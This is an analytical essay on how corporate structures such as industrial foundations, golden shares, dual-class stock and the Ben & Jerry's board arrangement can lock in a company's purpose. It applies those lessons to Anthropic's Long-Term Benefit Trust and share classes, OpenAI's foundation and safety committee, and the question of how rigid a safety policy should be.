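### No monthly figure and no monopoly

Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so the public can soon tell whether a central bank is failing. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk this way. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%, and if the annual chance is 0.1%, it is about 99%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore barely help to distinguish a careless safety body from one that had made the company ten times safer.

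The company could judge the body by measurable results, such as how often outside attackers get past the safeguards the body approved. These figures are useful, but they cover only known kinds of attack, and a body judged on them may neglect the rest. The same lack of data makes it hard to tell whether the body is too strict. When a central banker causes a needless recession, the harm appears in the unemployment figures, but no statistic records the benefits lost when a model isn't released.

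A central bank also has no rival issuer at home, so when it raises interest rates, borrowers cannot get cheaper dollars from a competitor. Customers can, however, go to a less careful developer if a safety body delays a model.

Strictness can still reduce the total risk. Suppose a company has 40% of the market and its rivals have 60%. Each percentage point carries 1 unit of risk at the company and 1.5 at its rivals, which makes 130 units in all. Strict safeguards cut the company's risk per point to 0.25 but drive some customers to its rivals. The total stays below 130 as long as the company loses fewer than 24 of its 40 points. A safety body would have to estimate that loss before each decision, and most of the information about it would come from managers who want to release the model.

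## Foundations, golden shares and dual-class stock as locks on a company's purpose

The people who control a company's votes can change the charter that gives a safety body its powers. Some founders have therefore tried to keep control with people they trust. They may give the company to a foundation, create a golden share (which carries a veto but little or no economic value), or issue dual-class stock (in which some shares have far more voting power than their economic stake). Some of these arrangements are more than a century old, so researchers know more about them than about any governance arrangement AI developers have created.

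### Companies that belong to foundations

An industrial foundation is a non-profit that controls a business. It has no owners, so a hostile bidder cannot buy it and can win control of the company only if the foundation agrees to sell.

The foundations behind the optics company Carl Zeiss, the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk can each block a takeover of their company or a change to its articles. The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and gave it his stake in the company. His 1896 statute limited managers' pay to ten times the average worker's. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters still elects its directors. Novo Nordisk's foundation funds medical research.

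| Company | What its foundation holds | How the lock could end |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Zeiss | All the shares | A change to the foundation's statute, which forbids selling them |
| Carlsberg | About 30% of the capital and 77% of the votes | A change to the foundation's charter, which sets a minimum holding |
| Novo Nordisk | About 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes | A change to the foundation's articles, which forbid selling its high-vote shares |

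Novo Nordisk's high-vote shares make up about 24% of the capital, and each carries ten times the votes of an ordinary share. That gives them 240 / (240 + 76), or 76%, of the votes. The rest of the foundation's votes come from its ordinary shares.

In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation relaxed the ownership rule in its charter. The rule had required it to own at least 51% of the brewery's capital, which made it hard for the brewery to issue new shares for acquisitions. The foundation lowered the minimum to 25%, provided that it kept a majority of the votes. Danish foundations need a public authority's approval for such changes, so the directors could not have done this alone.

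Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for three decades. His *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) compared Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed about as well as the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he wrote with three colleagues, found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates often quote an estimate from this research that about 60% of them survive for 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies.

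Founders rarely leave a failing company to a foundation, so some of that difference probably arises because foundations start with healthier companies. Low management turnover could also mean either patience or weak supervision. Novo Nordisk's foundation, at least, is willing to intervene. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, the foundation pushed out the chair and six other directors and put its own chair in charge of the company's board.

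The good results may not carry over to a company whose purpose conflicts with profit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs a steady flow of dividends to fund its research grants, so it wants much the same as other investors. A foundation that existed to make an AI developer hold back dangerous models would often want the opposite. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) also found that Danish companies were more profitable when the foundation kept its distance from their management, but a foundation that enforces a safety policy has to get involved.

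A foundation may also want to give up control. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey supports a school for children in need, and in 2002 its trustees decided to sell its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained an injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The attorney general kept the trust in control against its trustees' wishes, but he did so to protect the local community rather than the trust's purpose.

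### Golden shares, public and private

When the British government privatised companies in the 1980s, it often kept a special share with a face value of £1. Its share in the carmaker Jaguar barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the company until the end of 1990. When Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, the government chose to give up its veto more than a year early, although the share was still legally sound.

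From 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against most of the state vetoes it reviewed, because they discouraged foreign investors and so restricted the free movement of capital. It rejected a French rule that required a minister's approval for large holdings in the oil company Elf Aquitaine without giving precise criteria. Britain lost a case over its golden share in the airport operator BAA in 2003. In 2007 the court ruled against a German law that capped any shareholder's votes in Volkswagen at 20% while letting a holder of 20% block major decisions. Germany dropped the cap and kept the blocking threshold, which the court accepted in 2013.

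Belgium won its case because its minister could oppose the sale of strategic gas pipelines only within 21 days and only to protect the national energy supply, and had to give reasons that a court could review. A European government that took a golden share in an AI developer would face the same test, but private shareholders would not.

Steward ownership is a private use of the golden share. People closely involved in the company hold nearly all the votes but cannot sell them for a profit. Any outside investors receive a return but no control. A separate foundation holds a golden share, which lets it veto a sale of the company or a change to these rules. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave the Purpose Foundation such a veto.

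The veto holder does not run the business and gains nothing from a sale, so it has little reason to agree to one. But the veto normally protects only the ownership rules, so the stewards can still change everything else, including any safety policy.

### Founders with extra votes

In a typical dual-class company, the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. A founder with just over 9% of all the shares therefore has a majority of the votes, and can elect every director and block any change to the charter. This lock usually ends when the founder sells, because the high-vote shares then become ordinary ones. Some charters also end it on a fixed date, or when the founder dies or leaves.

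Dual-class stock has become much more common, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the returns.

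The advantage of dual-class stock appears to fade as companies age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but the premium disappeared within about six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, examined 157 dual-class companies in 2018. Seven or more years after going public, those whose extra votes never expired traded at a significant discount to those whose charters included an expiry.

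A founder's vision is usually said to be most valuable early on, while the harm from being unable to remove the founder grows over time. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, therefore wants the extra votes in dual-class stock to expire within seven years unless shareholders of each class vote to renew them. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel also favour an expiry date, which shareholders without extra votes could extend. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon reply in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed number of years is arbitrary, and that expiry is better triggered by events such as the founder's departure.

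These studies measure value to shareholders, who may gain when a company drops an expensive safeguard. For a safety policy, it matters more who receives the founder's power when it expires. If the extra votes lapse, control passes to investors, perhaps just as the company's models become most dangerous. A charter could pass the votes to trustees instead.

### Supermajority terms in ordinary companies

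Many companies without a dominant founder have protected their boards in other ways. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell built an entrenchment index that gives a company one point for each of six such protections it has.

| Protection | What it does |
|---|---|
| Staggered board | Only some of the directors face election each year |
| Limits on bylaw amendments | Stockholders find it harder to change the bylaws |
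| Supermajority for mergers | A merger needs more than a simple majority |
| Supermajority for charter amendments | A charter change needs more than a simple majority |
| Poison pill | The company can flood a hostile bidder with new shares |
| Golden parachute | Executives receive large payments if they lose their jobs after a takeover |

Companies that scored higher on the index had lower market values relative to their assets, and their shares returned less between 1990 and 2003. The other 18 provisions in the same database had no such link. The index provides little evidence about supermajority requirements for charter amendments alone, because only about 3% of the companies had one in the 1990s.

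Economists dispute whether entrenchment lowers a company's value. Lehn, Patro and Zhao (2007) found that companies with low valuations in the early 1980s, before most of these protections spread, had more of them in the 1990s. Once they controlled for the earlier valuations, the protections were no longer associated with lower value in the 1990s. Companies with low valuations may have adopted the protections because they expected takeover bids. Cremers and Ferrell (2014) collected data going back to 1978 and still found that weaker shareholder rights were associated with lower value. The link between shareholder rights and share returns disappeared after about 2001, perhaps because investors had learned to price in the difference.

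Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015) offer a reason why entrenchment could be useful. They found that newly listed companies had more takeover defences when they depended on a large customer, supplier or partner. The defences reassured those partners that a new owner would not abandon the relationship, and made the companies that had such partners more valuable. An AI developer might want to reassure governments or safety researchers in the same way, but takeover defences only assure them that the same people will stay in charge.

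Supermajority terms can also be stricter than they look, because the threshold is often a fraction of all shares rather than of votes cast. If a change needs two-thirds of all shares and the holders of 80% vote, the change needs about 83% of the votes cast. Stockholders who don't vote therefore help to keep the existing rule in place.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

The sale of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tested whether a company's mission can survive under a commercial owner. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class stock after it went public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in April 2000 the board accepted an offer from the consumer goods company Unilever of $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total, according to Just Food. Page and Katz (2012) reject the popular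 belief that corporate law forced the sale, because the company had takeover defences that its board could have tested.

Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power. Fried and Reiter set out the terms.

| Matter | Who had the power after 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nine of the 11 board seats | The independent directors, who chose their own successors and whom only a majority of them could remove |
| Chief executive, finances and operations | Unilever, after consulting board members about the chief executive |
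| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| Use and licensing of the brand | The chief executive, but the board could stop uses that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

The arrangement held for two decades, despite some conflict. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. At times the directors considered suing.

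Ben & Jerry's and Unilever broke openly in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Its Unilever-appointed chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel by other means, which the board publicly disowned. At least six American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Unilever also published disappointing results that July, so neither figure measures the cost of the boycott alone.

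In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's board sued within days, arguing in *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) that Unilever had acted without its consent. They settled in December, and Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking the donations and censoring statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, saying that the trustees were resisting an audit.

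Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum amended the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to add a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January only two of eight directors were left, both linked to the parent company and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

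On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments.

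Five days later the company named three new independent directors, with backgrounds in civil rights, economic equity and free speech, and signalled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. According to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026), as of 1 December the lawsuit continues and the old foundation expects to close by the end of the year. The brand's sales have grown 9% so far this year.

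### Why the Ben & Jerry's lock failed

Fried and Reiter blame the independent directors, who answered to nobody. The directors hurt Unilever's investors and defeated their own aim, since the Israeli licensee now has permanent rights rather than a contract that was about to expire. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, but the outcome in Israel is not in doubt. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead blames the structure, which left a subsidiary with a social purpose exposed to an unchecked parent company.

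The second explanation accounts for more of what happened after 2021. The board could object to a use of the brand, but Unilever controlled the staff, the money and, in practice, the Israeli rights. Unilever's successor then rewrote the rules on who could serve on the board. A better-behaved board might have avoided the fight, as earlier boards had for 20 years, but it would have kept its powers only as long as the owner tolerated them.

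The mission was also vague. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on Israel fell outside the company's historical mission and broke its promise to be nonpartisan. But the same mission statement includes eliminating injustice in "international communities", so the board's reading was at least arguable. A rule such as "no release before a published risk assessment" would be much less open to dispute.

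An AI developer that gave a safety board similar powers would need to put the directors' terms and eligibility in the charter, where the owner could not change them without the board's consent. It should also state who can sue, over what and at whose expense. In 2026, most of the Ben & Jerry's directors' claims failed before a judge had considered whether Unilever had done what they alleged, although the right to sue had looked like their strongest guarantee in 2000.

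### What the holder wants

All these instruments give power to whoever holds them. They protect a safety policy while the holders want to keep it, but they also protect the holders' freedom to drop it. The British government waived its golden share in Jaguar, Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company, and Ben & Jerry's accepted Unilever's offer without testing its defences.

Dual-class stock is the weakest of the three for locking in a safety policy. A founder with 60% of the votes could loosen the policy even if the other stockholders objected, perhaps because they feared liability for an accident. The same stock would help if the founder wanted to keep the policy and investors wanted to drop it, but the public cannot know in advance which will happen. Anthropic's co-founders, who together hold a single share with 50.1% of most stockholder votes, could end up wanting either to keep the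 company's policy or to loosen it.

A foundation or golden share can do better because its founding document can name the commitment and limit what the holder may agree to. Danish foundations also have a public supervisor to hold them to the commitment, but a private golden share has no comparable supervisor unless the charter or a contract appoints one.

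## How Anthropic's and OpenAI's control structures can be changed

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a body that investors cannot vote out chooses directors. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the board through a special share, and at OpenAI it is a non-profit foundation. Anthropic's rules are spread across its charter, a trust agreement and a second special share held by the founders, while some of OpenAI's most important rules are promises to state attorneys general, so neither company has a single amendment article like a constitution's.

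### Three ways to change the 2023 trust

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not by itself make its directors favour the mission over profit. The company therefore added a new Class T stock, which only the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold and which lets them elect directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

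The number of directors the trust elected grew in steps. In the first half of 2024 it elected one of five, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that it would gain a second seat that July. The last step, which gave the trust a majority, was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, so fast fundraising brought the majority forward.

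Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the board or with the other stockholders. Alternatively, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this last option as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power.

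*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on a copy of the charter obtained from the state of Delaware, identifies the vote needed to change the trust's provisions, which the charter called the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach it in two ways. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one was 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The other was a majority of the founders' stock together with a majority of the investors' preferred stock. The 75% requirement rose to 85% in November 2025.

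With a 75% threshold, holders of just over 25% of the counted votes could save the trust, and with an 85% threshold, just over 15% would be enough. But the rule has two routes, so it is only as strict as the easier one. Founders and early investors who agreed with each other might have been able to use the second route long before anyone gathered 85% of the votes.

### An amendment rule nobody could read

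Anthropic's charter contained only some of the rules governing the trust, and the company did not publish the trust agreement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the charter no longer let stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The post concluded that any means of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

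That inference points to a general weakness in special shares. Even if a charter fully protects a share, its holder is still exposed if another document lets somebody replace the trustees or tell them how to vote. loops also noticed that the charter referred to an unpublished voting agreement. The trust had apparently joined this agreement, which might have bound its choice of directors.

On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its registration statement. Both are among the 33 exhibits listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Outsiders had waited three years for this disclosure. A commitment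 can reassure legislators or prospective staff only if they know how the company could get out of it, and at least part of that information was in the unpublished trust agreement.

### Five classes of stock

The structure described in the registration statement is now in force. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the offering. The total rose to about $93.5 billion because the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock.

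| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No | A holder loses it on joining a competitor |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No | Fewer than three founders remaining in that company for 90 days |
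| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes | It generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No | No expiry date |

Stockholders decide almost everything by general vote, except the trust's board seats. The founders' share of that vote therefore lets them choose who fills the remaining seats, and new Class A shares cannot dilute it. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. He puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep their control through Class F if they did. Two charities have also given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares.

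Class F protects the company from investors only while a majority of the founders agree on how to vote the share. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a resolution and the founders are deadlocked, the founders' 50.1% also divides 60 to 40, and the resolution passes. A serious dispute among the founders about safety is one of the likelier causes of such a deadlock, and it would leave the decision to the investors whose control Class F was meant to prevent.

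Power also becomes more concentrated as founders leave. When only three remain, two of them can direct a majority of the general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving overlapping three-year terms. Staggering the terms slows a takeover, because a buyer who wins one year's election gains only about a third of the seats open to the general vote.

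### Who can overrule the trust now

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust fills only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

An empty seat further weakens the trust's control. In May 2026 a trust-elected director resigned, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by the other stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. Under that rule, if the trustees are slow to agree on a candidate, management decides tied votes. A better rule would give the tie-breaking vote to a trust-elected director until the trustees fill the seat.

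The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Because Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, that committee need not be independent, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it. The notice gives management time to argue against a candidate, but not the power to veto one.

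Trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They act mainly through the directors they elect and the advice they give. Their only formal role in changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is to give their view.

As Mowshowitz points out, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which means the company has changed who controls the failsafe. In 2023 any sufficiently large majority of voting stockholders could use it. Since the offering, any override that counted general votes would fail without the founders, because everyone else's shares add up to 49.9%. Outside investors can therefore no longer remove the trust on their own.

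Employees are a plausible second group whose consent could be required for changes, since some have left AI companies over safety. But their jobs and stock give them much the same commercial interests as the founders. An employee who leaves in protest and joins another developer also loses the Class E vote.

If the trustees think the board has loosened a threshold in the safety policy too far, they can remove the directors they elected and choose others. A new majority can then restore the old text, provided the seat that needs extra approval does not cause a delay. With three directors against four, the founders cannot win a board vote, so they would have to win over the employees and overrule the trust. If the trustees are content with the loosening, nobody else in the structure is likely to reverse it.

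The board proposes charter amendments and stockholders approve them, so a determined trust can block most amendments through its directors, and the founders can block any amendment through Class F.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else will hold Class T. According to KSL's article, the company said in the filing that it wanted to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit, even if the new holder had no such duty. But those provisions require directors to balance several interests, and a hostile holder could elect directors who balanced them very differently.

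### OpenAI's foundation

A legal power can be useless in practice. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Fortune* (2026), and investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *Fortune* mentions reported safety concerns as a reason for the dismissal, whereas an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board.

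OpenAI's governing documents gave the staff no right to overrule the directors. The staff could do it because the company was worth little without them and a rival employer was ready to hire them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation could both still be overridden in this way, and employees of a listed company have even more reason to worry about how a crisis would affect its share price.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and the authority to appoint and remove every director of the business. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces that authority to a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. The foundation exercises its authority through special voting rights, so selling more shares to investors does not reduce it.

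The memorandum also covers the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over an ordinary release. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, while Anthropic's directors must balance the two.

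Several things could undo the arrangement.

The foundation's own board is the most likely. Its directors choose their successors, and many also sit on the board of the business, so foundation directors who voted to dismiss the commercial board would often be dismissing colleagues or themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but says of those directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, as does Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

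The attorneys general provide the outside check. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, must receive advance notice of significant governance changes. These officials resemble the public authority that had to approve the Carlsberg Foundation's new charter, but they are elected politicians with other priorities. A later attorney general could agree to relax the memorandum or neglect it. An attorney general's interest in keeping a large employer in the state might also matter, as local interests did in the Hershey case.

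The committee may also fail to act. Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. Aprill points out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about its governance, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a committee that doesn't step in is satisfied with these decisions or just deferring to them.

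### Blocking, overriding and expiring

| Body | What it can block | Who can override or change it | What its power depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Board decisions it opposes, by replacing its directors | The founders and employees together | Prompt appointments; Class T has no expiry date |
| Anthropic's founders | Anything that needs a general stockholder vote | Class A holders, if the founders deadlock | At least three founders staying in their company |
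| Anthropic's employees | An attempt by the founders to overrule the trust | Nobody, on the few matters that are theirs | Holders not joining a competitor |
| OpenAI Foundation | Commercial directors it does not want | Its own directors, subject to the attorneys general | The special voting rights and the promises behind them |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The release of a model | The foundation's board, if California's attorney general accepts the change | The memorandum staying in force |

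Anthropic's structure is harder to change by agreement among a few friends, because the trustees are separate people who hold no equity, as Anthropic stressed when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment. OpenAI's structure is better suited to dealing with dangerous models, because its committee can act on the day of a release, while Anthropic's trustees would have to change the board first.

### Protecting the mission or the founders

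The case for these structures is that without them, large investors could press for faster releases or back a takeover. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their Class N stock gives them no general vote. An early comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such investors must have more power than the trust or employees, because otherwise they would not have invested. Another reply suggested that they might just think it unlikely that anyone would use those powers against them. On voting rights, the new share classes support the second view.

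Investors can also influence Anthropic through the terms of their funding. Rijo reports that in October Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and a long pause in releases would presumably cut revenue. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a trust that wanted a pause would have to consider whether the company could afford it.

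Critics worry more about the founders. Mowshowitz expects them to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. Anthropic considers the founders especially well suited to protect its mission. That may be true of these seven people in 2026, but the Class F share lasts as long as three of them stay, with no review of whether they still deserve it. If the trustees voted every five years on whether to renew it, the share would still protect against investors, and the founders would face a check.

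Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The backgrounds of its four members support his view. Neil Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Bernanke is an economist and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government. One seat is vacant, and Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields it wants represented. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker quotes, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". But a trustee of good character may still be unable to tell whether a test of model capabilities is sound.

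The most serious criticism is that these structures entrench people but not the safety policy. A board that satisfied the trustees and founders could delete half of the RSP without amending any share rights.

This criticism applies only partly to OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets the written thresholds. The committee would keep that power if management loosened the Preparedness Framework. But it could not stop management from loosening the framework, and it would then have to justify each halt when the written policy allowed the release.

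## How rigid a safety policy should be when knowledge changes fast

Whether Anthropic and OpenAI should entrench the text of their safety policies, as well as the people who control them, depends on how likely the text is to prove wrong.

Entrenchment stops some changes that a company makes for its own benefit, and also some that would correct mistakes. It pays when

q·b·H > p·g·L.

On the left, q is the chance that the company tries a self-serving loosening, H is the harm this would do, and b is the share of such attempts that entrenchment blocks. On the right, p is the chance that the rule proves wrong, L is the loss from keeping it anyway, and g is the share of corrections that entrenchment blocks. L includes danger as well as lost revenue, since a bad rule can occupy staff who would otherwise work on a more serious problem.

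The table uses invented numbers, with q = 0.2, b = 0.6, H = 100 and L = 50 throughout.

| | Chance the rule proves wrong (p) | Corrections blocked (g) | Harm prevented | Cost of blocked corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Rule that dates quickly | 0.7 | 0.6 | 12 | 21 |
| The same rule with a more selective procedure | 0.7 | 0.3 | 12 | 10.5 |

A rule with a one-in-three chance of going out of date each year has about a 0.7 chance (p) of doing so within three years. At that p, entrenching the rule does more harm than good in the second row of the table, but slightly more good than harm in the third, where the procedure lets more corrections through.

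Rearranging the condition gives b/g > pL/(qH), so how well a procedure separates unsound loosenings from sound ones matters more than how many it blocks overall. In the earlier example with seven directors and five trustees, adding the trustees' consent to a simple board majority blocks 68% of the unsound loosenings that the board would pass and only 6% of the sound ones. Requiring six directors' votes instead blocks 94% of the unsound ones and 40% of the sound ones. The ratio b/g is about 12 for the trustees and 2.3 for the six votes, although both ratios are calculated on the assumption that members judge independently.

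### A floor with freedom above it

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much freedom people should leave themselves if they expect to be both tempted and better informed later. In its model, a person will divide an income between spending c and saving k. Judged in advance, the best division maximises θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure satisfaction and θ is how urgently the person will need the money. When the time comes, the person will instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1 and a smaller β means a stronger temptation to spend.

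The person can rule out some choices in advance, but only the later self will know the level of need, θ. If outsiders could verify θ, a contract could prescribe the right division for every level, and there would be no trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person will sometimes want to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify. The freedom to spend that much has no value, so a minimum can remove it without harm.

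Suppose a company divides 100 units of staff time between releasing a model and building safeguards. Its urgency θ is equally likely to be any value from 0.5 to 1.5, β is 0.8, and U and W are logarithms. The best floor for safeguards is then about 44 units.

| Urgency of release | Best amount for safeguards, judged in advance | Company's choice without a floor | Company's choice with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
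| 0.5 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 35 | 44 |

The floor constrains the company whenever urgency exceeds 1. Above 1.25, the floor is higher than ideal, but the company cannot prove that its case is that urgent. If temptation grows and β falls to 0.6, the best floor rises to 48 and constrains the company in 86% of cases.

A floor is all the person needs if one further condition holds. Let F(θ) be the probability that urgency is no higher than θ, and f(θ) its density. Then F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ) must never fall as θ rises towards the point where the floor starts to bind. Many common distributions satisfy this condition, including the one in the example. The condition fails if moderately urgent cases are much rarer than ordinary ones, and removing some middle options too can then help. A company might then have to choose between full safeguards and an openly declared exception,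 with no small concessions in between.

In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two results from the original paper. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", or deliberate waste, even when there are only two possible levels of need, and that the waste can occur at the highest level of need. A company could imitate this by letting its board lower a safeguard only if the company also left some of its computing power idle. The waste would deter the board from claiming urgency too often.

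Amador and colleagues also apply their model to constitutions that limit government spending, where the floor becomes a spending cap. Halac and Yared extend it to shocks that persist over time, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. A flaw that researchers find in a capability threshold in March will probably still be there in June, so the company may need to move the floor itself.

The theory supports a firm minimum with discretion above it. But AI safeguards have no common scale on which to set that minimum, and requiring a minimum level of the wrong safeguard may protect nobody.

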